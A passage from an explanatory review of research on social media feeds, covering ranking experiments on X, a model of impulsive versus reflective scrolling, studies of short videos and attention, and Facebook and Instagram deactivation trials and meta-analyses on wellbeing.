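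People also felt less angry and less sad while scrolling through a feed with fewer hostile posts. By the end of the week, there was no clear difference in the emotions they remembered feeling. The experiment was too short to show whether the warmer feelings lasted.

Ranking can therefore affect how people feel about the other party, even though switching between X's two standard feeds had no effect on affective polarisation in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues. The browser extension made a much more targeted change by removing nearly all hostile posts from view, whereas both of X's feeds contain plenty of politics.

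The effect on use is less certain. In the 2024 version of the paper, Piccardi and colleagues detected no significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts. People whose feeds had fewer hostile posts opened X 1.49 times a day, compared with 1.53 times for their comparison group. According to ScienceBlog, the published study found that the group with fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, but reacted to a slightly larger share of what they saw.

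If that loss is real, a company that ranks by engagement has a reason to keep hostile posts near the top. But those posts may rank highly because they are political rather than because they are hostile. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts did no better than moderate ones. An algorithm that promotes political posts in general would therefore promote hostile ones too.

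Most participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X, so they were less likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. However, they had agreed to use X only in a desktop browser. Stanford (2025) stresses that the extension works without X's help, but this meant it could only rearrange posts that X had already sent to participants, not search all of X's posts for better ones.

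### An impulsive self and a reflective self

David Lazer, who worked on the Meta studies, told Fortune (2023) that algorithms help people by "making it easier for people to do what they’re inclined to do". But people are often inclined to do things they would rather not do. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of crisps without knowing whether the guest loved them or is hoping somebody will move the bowl out of reach.

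In this model, each user has two selves who share one feed. The impulsive self reacts to the current item and, if tempted, goes straight on to the next. The reflective self gets control only when the impulsive self isn't tempted, and it leaves once it has had enough. It also decides whether to open the app, based partly on how long the impulsive self is likely to keep scrolling.

Four quantities determine what happens:

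- **v** is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- **W** is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- **q** is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- **p** is the chance that an item tempts the impulsive self to continue, which the researchers call "moreishness".

If the person opens the app, the expected number of items and the expected net value of the visit are:

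items = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

value = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items the reflective self wants. The second covers the items the person watches afterwards, when the reflective self gets nothing from the feed and loses W each time.

Suppose a man opens a video app to relax after work. A video he wants is worth 2 to him, the same time spent elsewhere is worth 1, and q is 0.9, so he wants ten videos on average. The table shows what happens when the app makes its videos more tempting but no better, and when it instead holds his real interest for longer.

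| What the app does | p | q | Videos per visit | Net value to him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
| More tempting | 0.50 | 0.90 | 11 | 9 |
| Much more tempting | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 6 |
| Very hard to leave | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Slightly harder still | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0, because he stops visiting | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.95 | 20 | 20 |

As the videos become more tempting, his viewing nearly doubles while the value he gets falls by 90%. When they become one step more tempting, a visit is worth less to him than staying away, so he quits. If the app tracked only his viewing, its data would show steady growth and then a sudden, unexplained departure.

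It also couldn't distinguish the 19 videos that are worth almost nothing to him from the 20 that are worth 20. Both versions would look like large improvements in an A/B test of session length. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants to make its users happy, so the problem would remain even if nobody cared about advertising revenue.

In the model, more tempting videos can benefit the man if they are also more enjoyable. Suppose v rises from 2 towards 3 as p rises towards 1. He would then be best off watching about 12 videos per visit. Maximising engagement would help him up to that point, but it would keep increasing the number he watches to nearly 30, when the visit would again be worth nothing to him.

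The model probably overstates how well people decide when to open the app. It assumes that the reflective self correctly predicts the downsides of a visit and never makes a visit it expects to regret. If so, return visits would be a more reliable guide than session length to what people want, which would be a reason to train recommenders on retention. But participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment underestimated their future use, and most checked their phones as soon as they woke up. If the impulsive self opens the app too, more frequent visits could also leave people worse off. The model doesn't include habit, so it can't show how a person's use might grow over several months.

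It also assumes that a person's reflective self is always right about what is good for them. Someone who planned to read about pensions but spent ten minutes laughing at dog videos instead may have made a good choice.

### Ranking by what people say they want

A platform can learn something about what users want on reflection by asking them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). For each person, they collected the first ten tweets from Twitter's engagement-based feed and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. They mixed the tweets together and asked questions about each one, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

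Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, by 0.06 standard deviations, so the feed doesn't seem to hold their attention only by exploiting their weaknesses. For political tweets, however, they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 standard deviations.

The tweets the algorithm selected were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and by 0.75 among political tweets. More of them attacked the reader's political opponents or allies, and readers felt worse about the opposing side afterwards.

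Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want more, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. These tweets expressed more happiness and less anger than those in the engagement-based feed, and were less partisan.

The feed based on people's considered wishes reduced partisanship almost entirely by removing tweets from the other side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, but attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People's considered wishes can therefore be one-sided too, and a feed that follows them may show people less of what their opponents think. Another version, which broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, avoided much of this problem.

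Some of the improvement could come from how the study collected the ratings. A person who has just called a tweet angry may be more likely to reject tweets like it, and people may claim to want more worthwhile things than they do. The third feed also had only about 20 tweets to choose from, and Twitter had picked half of them for engagement. With millions to choose from, it might have found polite tweets from the other side.

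Nobody scrolled through the third feed, so the study can't show whether ranking by stated preferences would reduce use. Milli and colleagues mention a workshop at which experts from seven platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention. A feed that gives people more of what they ask for might therefore bring them back more often, and rising use could then be a sign that the feed had improved.

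### Testing a feed with no natural order

These experiments are hard to repeat on TikTok, because short-video feeds have no real chronological equivalent. Facebook can remove its ranking and still show posts from friends. But some TikTok users Vombatkere and colleagues studied saw hardly any videos from accounts they followed, so a chronological feed of those accounts would remove nearly everything they watch. Their use would surely fall, but that wouldn't show how much the personalised ranking had contributed.

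A better comparison would be a feed of videos that are popular in the user's country, shown in the same order to everybody. It would still be endless and full of strangers' videos, so it would differ from the usual feed only in lacking personalisation. TikTok could test whether personalisation makes light users more likely to become heavy ones by randomly giving this feed to some new users and comparing them with other new users over a year.

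A year-long experiment would matter because the experiments on Meta's apps and X lasted three months at most. The workshop participants in Sigerson and colleagues' report said the effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If so, a seven-week experiment would capture about two-thirds of the effect and a three-month experiment almost nine-tenths. But follow lists and habits could take longer to change, and the Post's light users were still watching more in the fifth month.

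Even a long trial would miss part of the effect if it changed the feeds of only a small share of users. Creators would keep making posts that suit the algorithm, and those posts would also appear in chronological feeds, which Milli and colleagues warn could hide some of the algorithm's influence on what people see. To measure this influence, a platform would have to switch the feed for everyone in several randomly chosen regions, so that people's friends and local creators changed their behaviour too.

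## Attention: experiments with short videos and blocked phones

Many people suspect that scrolling has shortened their attention span. To study this, researchers measure at least four different things, and an app could affect one without affecting the others.

| What researchers measure | Everyday example | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained attention | Reading a dull report without drifting off | Accuracy on a repetitive computer task |
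| Inhibition | Leaving the phone alone when it buzzes | How often people press a key when they should hold back, or a questionnaire about self-control |
| Memory for intentions | Remembering to post a letter on the way home | Whether people follow an earlier instruction while busy with another task |
| Self-reported distraction | Feeling scatterbrained | A questionnaire for the person or, for children, a parent |

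### Ten minutes of TikTok

In *Short-Form Videos Degrade Our Capacity to Retain Intentions*, Chiossi, Haliburton and colleagues (2023) tested whether a break spent on social media harms prospective memory, which is memory for intentions. Sixty German speakers, aged 19 to 34, decided at a computer whether strings of letters were real words. They also had to remember to press that colour's special key instead of the usual one whenever the German word for blue, purple or green appeared. There were 16 colour words before a ten-minute break and 16 after it.

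During the break, 15 people scrolled through their own TikTok feed and 15 through their own Twitter feed. Another 15 watched a YouTube video picked from a list of ten, and the rest sat without a screen. The TikTok group's accuracy on the colour words fell from 80% to 49%, or from about 13 correct answers to 8. No other group's accuracy clearly changed. The TikTok group still told words from non-words as well as before, so general tiredness doesn't easily explain the drop.

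The drop is very large, but each group was small, and the researchers didn't assign the apps at random. They randomly assigned each person to either rest or use an app, but the app was always the one that person had used most in the previous week, so that the feed would be tailored to them. The comparison between TikTok and Twitter is therefore also a comparison between people who prefer TikTok and people who prefer Twitter.

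The groups may have differed from the start. The researchers' statistical model implies that accuracy after the break was about 95% for the people who rested and 98% for the Twitter group. Neither group had clearly changed, so both probably started well above the TikTok group's 80%. The groups didn't clearly differ on questionnaires about social media addiction and absent-minded phone use, but with 15 people in each, only a big difference would have shown up.

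Twitter users also jump quickly between topics, but mostly in text, while the YouTube group watched video without any jumping. Chiossi and colleagues therefore suspect that the combination of video and rapid switching causes the harm. Barton and Smyth (2025), in *Context-switching in short-form videos*, studied switching more directly in 45 people. Memory for intentions got worse in people who could swipe as often as they liked and improved in people whose swiping was limited. The Post's volunteers swiped faster as the months went by, so if fast swiping is the cause, heavier use could do more harm per minute. It's odd that watching short videos slowly should improve memory, but practice at the task might explain it.

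Short videos don't seem to impair every kind of attention. In a master's thesis, *Attention in the Age of Tiktok* (2025), Sutrisno found that people who had briefly watched TikTok and people who had done a puzzle performed no differently on a test of visual attention. *Swiping Disrupts Switching* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that, after watching short videos, people make less use of cues to prepare for a change of task. These few results suggest that any immediate effect is more on keeping track of what to do next than on attention in general.

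Both memory experiments tested people straight after the videos. The effect could have lasted five minutes or all afternoon.

### Two weeks without mobile internet

Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, studied a longer change in the opposite direction. They recruited 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada, with an average age of 32, who agreed to let an app block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Calls and text messages still worked, and people could go online on a laptop or tablet. About half, chosen at random, started immediately. The others started two weeks later and served as a comparison group until then.

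Only 266 people set up the block, and 119, about a quarter of those who had agreed to it, kept it on for at least ten of the 14 days. Participants' pay didn't depend on keeping the block on. Average phone use in the group that started first still roughly halved, from 314 minutes a day to 161.

The researchers measured sustained attention with a five-minute task. Pictures of cities and mountains appear one after another, and the person presses the space bar for every city but does nothing for a mountain. Nine pictures in ten are cities, so pressing soon becomes automatic, and someone whose mind wanders will press for mountains too. The task therefore measures inhibition as well as sustained attention. The score, called d′ ("d-prime"), is:

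d′ = z(share of cities pressed) − z(share of mountains pressed)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 98% becomes 2.05 and 25% becomes −0.67. Someone who presses for 98% of cities and 25% of mountains scores 2.05 + 0.67 = 2.72. If the mistaken presses fall to 20% of mountains, the score rises to 2.89.

The group that started first improved by about that much. The table shows the first two weeks, when only this group had the block. The last column is a rough calculation from the published averages and standard errors. It subtracts the waiting group's change from the blocking group's and divides the result by how much participants normally differ.

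| Measure (higher is better) | Blocking group | Waiting group | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained attention (d′) | 2.75 → 2.91 | 2.85 → 2.81 | about 0.3 |
| Wellbeing | 4.65 → 5.05 | 4.45 → 4.54 | about 0.3 |
| Mental health | 4.58 → 5.22 | 4.45 → 4.49 | about 0.4 |

When the waiting group later had its phones blocked, its attention score rose from 2.81 to 3.00, and its wellbeing and mental health also improved. Blocking phones improved wellbeing much more than the payment in the *Digital Addiction* experiment did, but it also cut use much more.

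People said they spent more time seeing others in person, exercising, being outdoors, reading and pursuing hobbies, and less time watching television and YouTube or reading the news. They slept slightly longer and felt more in control of themselves. In a statistical analysis, these changes accounted for part of the gains in wellbeing and mental health, but none of them explained the gain in sustained attention. Castelo and colleagues suggest that having fewer distractions may let people practise concentrating on one thing, but they didn't test this.

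### How much of the improvement came from the block

Participants knew the study was about phones and wellbeing, and 83% were keen to cut down before it began. They may have felt better partly because they expected to. There is some evidence of this in the waiting group, which reported fewer lapses of attention after the first two weeks even though it hadn't blocked anything and its test scores hadn't improved.

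Self-reports also showed a much larger effect than the test. In the blocking group, self-reported lapses fell by 0.79 standard deviations of the individual changes, while test performance improved by 0.24. Wishful thinking is less likely to affect the test, although people who expect to do well may try harder.

If the block itself caused the gain, people who kept it on should have improved more than people who didn't. They did, but only slightly. On the same kind of measure, sustained attention improved by 0.26 among people who kept to the block and by 0.23 among everyone. Castelo and colleagues think this kind of result means that using the phone less may be enough, without a complete block. The difference would also be small if much of the improvement came from taking part in the study.

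The study's most striking comparisons need some care. Castelo and colleagues equate the gain in attention with reversing ten years of age-related decline, or about a quarter of the gap between healthy adults and adults with ADHD. On the test, that is roughly the difference between pressing for one mountain in four and one in five. They also found a larger improvement in depression symptoms than antidepressants typically produce. But antidepressant trials usually measure the benefit over a placebo, whereas this study compared people before and after a change they knew about. The researchers also warn that their participants and treatment differed greatly from those in clinical studies.

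Another figure, that 91% of participants improved on at least one of attention, wellbeing and mental health, is much less impressive than it sounds, because most people would improve on at least one by chance. In the waiting group, which had no block, 46%, 47% and 52% improved on the three measures. If these improvements were independent, 86% of the group would improve on at least one (1 − 0.54 × 0.53 × 0.48). The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because wellbeing and mental health tend to move together.

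The gain in attention may have outlasted the block. Two weeks after the first group got its internet back, its phone use had risen to 265 minutes a day and its attention score had fallen from 2.91 to 2.85. That drop was small enough to be chance, so the gain could have been holding or fading. Only 244 people completed all three attention tests, and those who stayed in the study had better attention and mental health to begin with, so the results may not apply to people who struggle most.

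### What the correlations rest on

Headlines about short videos and "brain rot" mostly draw on correlations rather than experiments. *Feeds, Feelings, and Focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 71 studies covering 98,299 people. Heavier use of short videos went with poorer attention (a correlation of −0.38) and poorer inhibition (−0.41). Correlations run from −1 to 1, and squaring one gives the share of the differences between people that the two measures have in common, which is about 14% for attention.

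The attention result rests on far fewer than 71 studies, since only 14 measured any kind of cognition. All 14 took place in China and nearly all focused on compulsive viewing, as Brown (2025) points out in *Study: Short-Form Video Isn't Rotting Your Brain*, a sceptical article in the magazine *Reason*. According to Silicon Canals, most of the 14 asked people to rate their own attention and self-control instead of testing these abilities.

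The strength of the correlation depended on how the studies measured use:

| Measure of short-video use | Correlation with cognition | Correlation with mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent watching | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Score on an addiction scale | −0.37 | −0.32 |
| Emotional attachment to the apps | −0.55 | −0.14 |

Part of the link with addiction scales may come from their questions, because they ask about failed attempts to cut down, which are also a sign of poor self-control. A person who struggles to stop doing things they enjoy will score badly on both an addiction scale and a self-control questionnaire, even if the videos have not affected their mind.

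Brown reasonably argues that if watching damaged attention, viewing time should matter more, but errors in measuring that time would also weaken the correlation. In *Large meta-analysis links TikTok and Instagram Reels to poorer cognitive and mental health*, Dolan (2025) reports that many of the studies relied on people's own estimates of their use. If the true correlation between viewing time and cognition were −0.40, and people's estimates correlated at only 0.5 with their real viewing time, the observed correlation would be 0.5 × −0.40 = −0.20, which is what Nguyen and colleagues found.

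Most of the 71 studies measured people only once, so they can't show whether viewing or poor attention came first. About 87% looked for correlations, and the others compared groups. Fewer than half adjusted for other differences between people, such as age and sex, and only about a tenth adjusted for general social media use.

Nguyen and colleagues discuss a 2024 study by Lin and co-workers, which found that people who watched more short videos had poorer sustained attention. When the same team ran a longer experiment, watching short videos produced no significant change.

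### Children followed for four years

A study that follows the same people over time can at least show which came first. Researchers at the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden and Oregon Health & Science University followed 8,324 American children for four years from the age of nine or ten. The children reported how long they spent on social media, watching television or videos, and playing video games, and their parents rated their attention and hyperactivity.

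Children who used social media a lot gradually became less attentive, according to Karolinska Institutet's *Using social media may impair children's attention* (2025). Children who watched a lot of television or played a lot of games did not, and hyperactivity didn't increase in any group. The effect on an individual child was small, but the researchers argue it could matter across a whole population, because average social media use rose from about 30 minutes a day at age nine to two and a half hours at 13.

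The study also checked whether inattentive children are drawn to social media. Children who already had symptoms didn't later increase their use more than others, which is evidence against the idea that poor attention comes first. The evidence is weaker for adults because they can install whatever they like, while parents often control a ten-year-old's phone. *Digital behavior patterns and ADHD symptoms in late adolescents and young adults* found a strong link between ADHD symptoms and consuming information in fragments, but leaves open whether the habit affects attention, people with symptoms choose that kind of media, or both.

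Something else could also have changed both use and attention. A child who starts sleeping badly or is unhappy at a new school might scroll more and concentrate less. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) describes the results as showing a causal effect, but the order of events doesn't rule out causes like these.

Genes are another possible shared cause. The Karolinska team found the same pattern after accounting for genetic risk of ADHD and for family income. Yet a study of more than 4,200 children, described in Scimex's *Genetics may influence childhood attention issues more than screen time*, found that genes were involved in most of the link between screen time and attention problems.

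Both findings can be right, because the larger study looked at how attention changed in children who used social media, while the smaller one looked at screen time in general. Researchers also usually estimate genetic risk by adding up the small effects of many DNA variants. This estimate captures only part of what a child inherits, so adjusting for it can leave some genetic influence unaccounted for.

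### Is it the feed or the phone?

None of these studies separates the effect of personalised recommendations from the effects of phones or short videos in general. Castelo and colleagues' block removed maps, email and games from the phone along with every feed. In the German experiment, the Twitter group also had personal feeds, but its memory for intentions didn't suffer. The YouTube group had neither a personal feed nor a stream of short clips, so comparing it with the TikTok group can't show which of the two mattered.

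The study of children is no clearer. It counted TikTok as social media, but also Messenger, which is mainly for private messages. It put YouTube under television and video despite its recommendations, according to Open Forum's *The game blame*. That category showed no link with inattention. Torkel Klingberg, one of the researchers, suspects that the cause is messages and notifications, including the mere thought that a message might have arrived. If he is right, an app with a chronological feed could do the same harm.

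Having people swap phones could isolate the effect of personalisation. Half the participants would scroll through their own TikTok feed for ten minutes and half through a stranger's, all swiping at a fixed pace, before taking the memory test. If those who watched their own feed did worse, personalisation would be part of the cause, perhaps because people find it harder to stop thinking about videos chosen for them. Repeating the test the next morning would show whether the effect lasts.

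If the two groups did equally badly, any stream of short videos would be enough to disrupt memory. The recommender could still matter, because a personalised feed that is no worse per minute than a random one will do more harm if it gets people to watch for an hour instead of ten minutes.

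## Wellbeing: experiments in which people left or cut back

People who use social media heavily tend to be less happy, but their unhappiness could be causing the heavy use. In deactivation trials, researchers avoid this problem by paying a randomly chosen group to close their accounts for a few weeks and comparing their mood with that of people who kept theirs.

Before the American midterm elections of 2018, the economists Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow recruited 2,897 Facebook users and paid a random group of them to stay off the site for four weeks. Their influential trial, published as *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), found that wellbeing improved by about 0.09 standard deviations among those who left, compared with those who stayed. People who had felt worse at the start gained more. Those who left also knew less about the news afterwards.

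### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial from autumn 2020. The trial was part of the same collaboration with Meta as the chronological-feed experiment by Guess and colleagues. Meta's researchers took part, but the outside academics, whom Meta didn't pay, had the final say over the analysis and the text.

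Meta placed invitations at the top of the feeds of 10.6 million Facebook users and 2.6 million Instagram users. Fewer than 1% of them joined the study, which covered adults who used the app for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off the app for six weeks, until the day after the presidential election, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. The trial therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks away. Because both groups were offered money to stay off, everyone knew the study was about leaving, so that knowledge alone is less likely to explain a difference between the groups.

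Afterwards, participants rated how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks, from "never" to "all of the time". The researchers combined the three answers into one measure of emotional state.

| Effect of leaving | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| People in the main analysis | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Emotional state (standard deviations) | +0.060 | +0.041 |
| Happiness alone | +0.064 | +0.044 |
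| Minutes a day on the app | −37 | −20 |
| Minutes a day on all phone apps | −9 | no clear change |

The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result is less certain, because the researchers tested 61 outcomes, most of them political, and some would look significant by chance. Once they corrected for this, the Instagram effect no longer met the standard they had set in advance.

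Leaving Facebook helped people over 35 more than younger people. Leaving Instagram helped women aged 18 to 24 most, by 0.111 standard deviations, and every other group by less than half as much. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, and comparing several subgroups tends to turn up some differences by chance. But critics had worried about Instagram's effect on young women for years before the trial, so the result for young women is more believable than one nobody had predicted.

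The timing of the survey may have hidden part of the effect. Participants got their accounts back on 4 November and could answer until 18 November. Someone who answered on the last day was describing two weeks away from Facebook and two weeks back on it.

### How small is 0.06?

An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move a person in the middle from ahead of 50% of people to ahead of 52.4%. A randomly chosen person who had left Facebook would be in a better mood than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 51.7% of the time.

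The gain in happiness from leaving Facebook is equivalent to about five people in every 100 moving up one step on the survey scale, for example from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often", and the rest staying the same. It is about 22% of the average benefit of psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy, and the gain from leaving Instagram is about 15%. However, the comparison group's mood dropped by 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations around the election, and leaving either app would have offset roughly half of that drop or more.

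Most people wouldn't notice such a change, but it could matter across a large population. Suppose mood follows a bell curve and the lowest 10% of people need help. If everyone's mood rose by 0.06 standard deviations, about 9% would fall below the original cutoff. In a country with 10 million users, that would mean about 100,000 fewer people needing help.

The average would also be 0.06 if one person in 20 improved by 1.2 standard deviations and nobody else changed.

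### Where the time went

An app on some participants' phones recorded what they did instead. People who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of the time they saved on other apps, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. People who left Instagram spent all of the time they saved on other apps. The trial therefore mostly compares one set of feeds with another, and it provides little evidence about what would happen if people gave up all of them.

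This could be one reason why blocking all mobile internet, as Castelo and colleagues did, improved mental health by several times as much. Leaving Instagram didn't free up time to see friends in person, so that can't be how it helped. If the improvement is real, something about Instagram itself must be worse for mood than whatever people switched to.

### Project Mercury

In 2020 Meta also ran a deactivation study with the survey company Nielsen, code-named Project Mercury, but never published it. The results came out in November 2025, in court filings from a lawsuit by US school districts against Meta and other companies. According to Meta's documents, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves with others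 less.

The school districts allege that Meta then called off further work and blamed the findings on the "existing media narrative" about the company. One employee privately insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another warned that keeping quiet would resemble the tobacco industry's behaviour, according to Haidt and Rausch (2026) in *Social media is harming adolescents*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report.

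Meta denies the allegations and says it stopped the study because the method was flawed, ThePrint reports. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects", according to Fast Company. As in Castelo and colleagues' phone-blocking trial, people may have felt better partly because they expected to.

That is a real weakness of nearly every trial of this kind, because people know when they have quit Facebook, but it is also a reason to design a better study. The trial by Allcott and colleagues reduced the problem by having both groups leave for at least a week, and it still found an improvement. Meta's scientists worked on that trial in the same year, so the company didn't stop all research on leaving Facebook, although the trial's main purpose was to study politics. The reported passages about Project Mercury don't include the number of participants or the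 size of the effect, so we can't tell whether Meta found an effect larger than 0.06.

### The argument over pooled results

Many smaller trials have asked people to leave social media or cut back. A meta-analysis combines the results of such trials into one average, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 studies and found an average benefit of 0.088 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.018 to 0.197). Because the interval includes zero, he concluded that the evidence undermined claims that cutting back would improve mental health. Shores of Academia's *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments* quotes him as announcing that reducing social media time has "NO impact on mental health".

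His numbers don't support such a strong statement. The range includes zero, but also the 0.060 that Allcott and colleagues found for Facebook, and most of the benefits his critics claim. The studies therefore couldn't distinguish a small benefit from none.

Haidt and Rausch, who describe their chapter as the case for the prosecution, point out that some of the studies Ferguson pooled didn't reduce anyone's social media use. They also argue that he mixed depression and anxiety with broader measures of wellbeing, and very short trials with longer ones.

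In *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, Thrul, Devkota and colleagues (2025) removed seven studies and grouped the rest by how long the trial lasted. Trials shorter than a week made people feel worse, by 0.175 standard deviations, and trials of a week or more made them feel better, by 0.156, so averaging the two groups would hide both effects.

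Withdrawal could explain the difference. *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* describes earlier research in which people who gave up social media for a week had more cravings and boredom, and about 60% of them lapsed at least once. If such feelings fade after a few days, a two-day trial would capture the discomfort but end before the benefit appeared. But people who go offline for a weekend also miss messages and invitations, so their discomfort may come from feeling left out rather than from withdrawal.

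In *Unjustifiable Methods and How I plan to fix this*, the statistician Matthew Jané objected that the analysis behind the split used incorrect data and an artificial cut-off, which puts a six-day trial in one group and a seven-day trial in the other. Thrul and colleagues had also treated length as a continuous scale, and that analysis suggested that about three weeks might be best. However, it relied on only 19 studies, and nobody had randomly assigned people to different lengths. Length also isn't the only thing that matters, because two of the trials that Allcott and colleagues review lasted one week and had about the same number of participants, yet one found a benefit of 0.02 standard deviations and the other 0.47.

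Newer meta-analyses mostly find a benefit. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) pooled 32 trials with 5,544 people. Haidt and Rausch report that depression improved by 0.19 standard deviations, anxiety by 0.28 and wellbeing by 0.22. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) pooled ten trials and found that depression improved by 0.25. Longer trials didn't clearly work better. Cutting back appeared to help twice as much as quitting, though that difference could be due to chance.

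### Why small trials find bigger effects

The two newer meta-analyses find effects three to four times as large as the one Allcott and colleagues found for Facebook. Their trial had more people than the 32 trials in Burnell's meta-analysis combined. Small trials may explain part of the gap. With 70 people in each group, an estimated effect has to reach about 0.33 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.06, a trial that small can reach significance only by greatly overestimating it, and journals are more likely to publish significant results. A trial would need almost 9,000 people to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.06.

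May and colleagues found few signs of missing studies, and adjusting for them reduced their estimate only from 0.28 to 0.25. But such checks often fail to detect missing studies when there are only ten trials.

Differences in design and participants may also explain why the smaller trials found larger effects. Many restricted all social media, which makes it harder to switch to another feed. Their participants were mostly women in their early twenties, the group that gained most from leaving Instagram in the large trial. Many also compared people who cut back with people who changed nothing, which makes expectations more likely to influence the answers.

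Most of this evidence fits a benefit of between 0.05 and 0.25 standard deviations. The lower end seems more likely for an average adult who leaves one app, and the upper end for a young person who cuts back on all of them. The benefit could be larger for people who are already struggling. *Limiting Social Media Use Decreases Depression, Anxiety, and Fear of Missing Out* was a 2025 trial of 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25. Participants asked to limit social media to an hour a day for three weeks became less depressed and anxious than the comparison group, and slept better.

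None of these averages covers children. All the trials in Burnell's meta-analysis used students or other adults, and Allcott and colleagues recruited nobody under 18. Most experiments also come from the United States and Western Europe. *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned worldwide trial to test whether the results hold elsewhere.

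### Does harm rise with hours?

Surveys of teenagers suggest that heavier social media use is linked to lower wellbeing. Twenge, Diomino and Rio (2026), in *Adolescent life satisfaction and social media use*, analysed answers from more than 270,000 pupils aged 15 and 16 in 47 countries. Girls who used social media for less than an hour a day were the most satisfied with their lives, and satisfaction fell as hours increased. Haidt and Rausch cite a British study of 14-year-olds in which girls who spent more than five hours a day on social media were 2.65 times as likely to be depressed as girls who spent less than one.

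They also cite an estimate that each extra daily hour of social media use goes with 13% higher odds of depression. Five hours a day would then go with about 1.84 times the odds (1.13⁵). If 10% of teenagers who don't use social media are depressed, about 17% of those who use it for five hours a day would be.

If each hour did that much harm, heavy users should gain more from leaving. Allcott and colleagues found no clear difference in gains between people above and below the median level of use. However, their comparison group averaged only about 51 minutes a day on Facebook's phone app and 25 on Instagram's, so the heavier half would have included few people who used either for five hours a day.

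The researchers also calculated what they would have concluded about their own participants if they had used the usual survey methods instead of an experiment. The answers were wrong in unpredictable directions, sometimes suggesting a benefit where the experiment found harm, or the reverse. This is a good reason not to read the 13% as the effect of an hour of scrolling, since a lonely teenager may use social media for longer because she is lonely. Teenagers' lives also differ in ways that matter more than social media. According to the World Happiness Report (2026), moving from a weak to a strong sense of belonging at school is associated with a gain in life satisfaction six times as large as that associated with moving from high to low social media use.

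Lost sleep is one of the more plausible ways heavy use could cause harm. In a Pew Research Center survey cited by Haidt and Rausch, 45% of American teenagers said social media cut into their sleep. In the British study, sleeping less than seven hours a night was about as strongly linked with depression as spending five hours on social media. The two risks overlap, for example in a girl who scrolls until 2 a.m., so it would be wrong to add them together.

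If the harm comes mainly through lost sleep, the time of day may matter more than the total time spent. A light user who watches for 40 minutes after midnight could be worse off than someone who watches for two hours after school. In British pilot studies in 2026, some teenagers limited social media to 15 minutes a day, others avoided it from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., and others deleted the apps. EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs* reports that families found the overnight curfew easiest to keep and that it brought the most consistent improvements in sleep. The pilots were small and relied on teenagers' and families' own accounts, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the curfew.

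### What people give up

The deactivation trials measure a net effect, which already includes whatever people miss when they leave, and some people miss a lot. *Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being* points out that leaving can cut people off from information, practical help and offline groups that organise online. A new mother who leaves Facebook may feel calmer but stop hearing about the local playgroup.

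People who post and chat may also lose more from a break than people who only watch. *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* describes an experiment in which a week without Facebook and Instagram reduced positive feelings among active users but not passive ones.

Teenagers report benefits too. In the Pew survey that asked about sleep, 74% said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives and 52% said it made them feel more accepted or supported. Haidt and Rausch consider this irrelevant to whether the product is safe, since many teenagers would report benefits from alcohol as well. That is reasonable if the question is only whether some people come to harm, but anyone deciding whether to ban or leave social media also needs to know which benefits would be lost.

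### Using an app you wish didn't exist

Being cut off from a platform hurts only because other people are still on it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters by asking American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The main results cover 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

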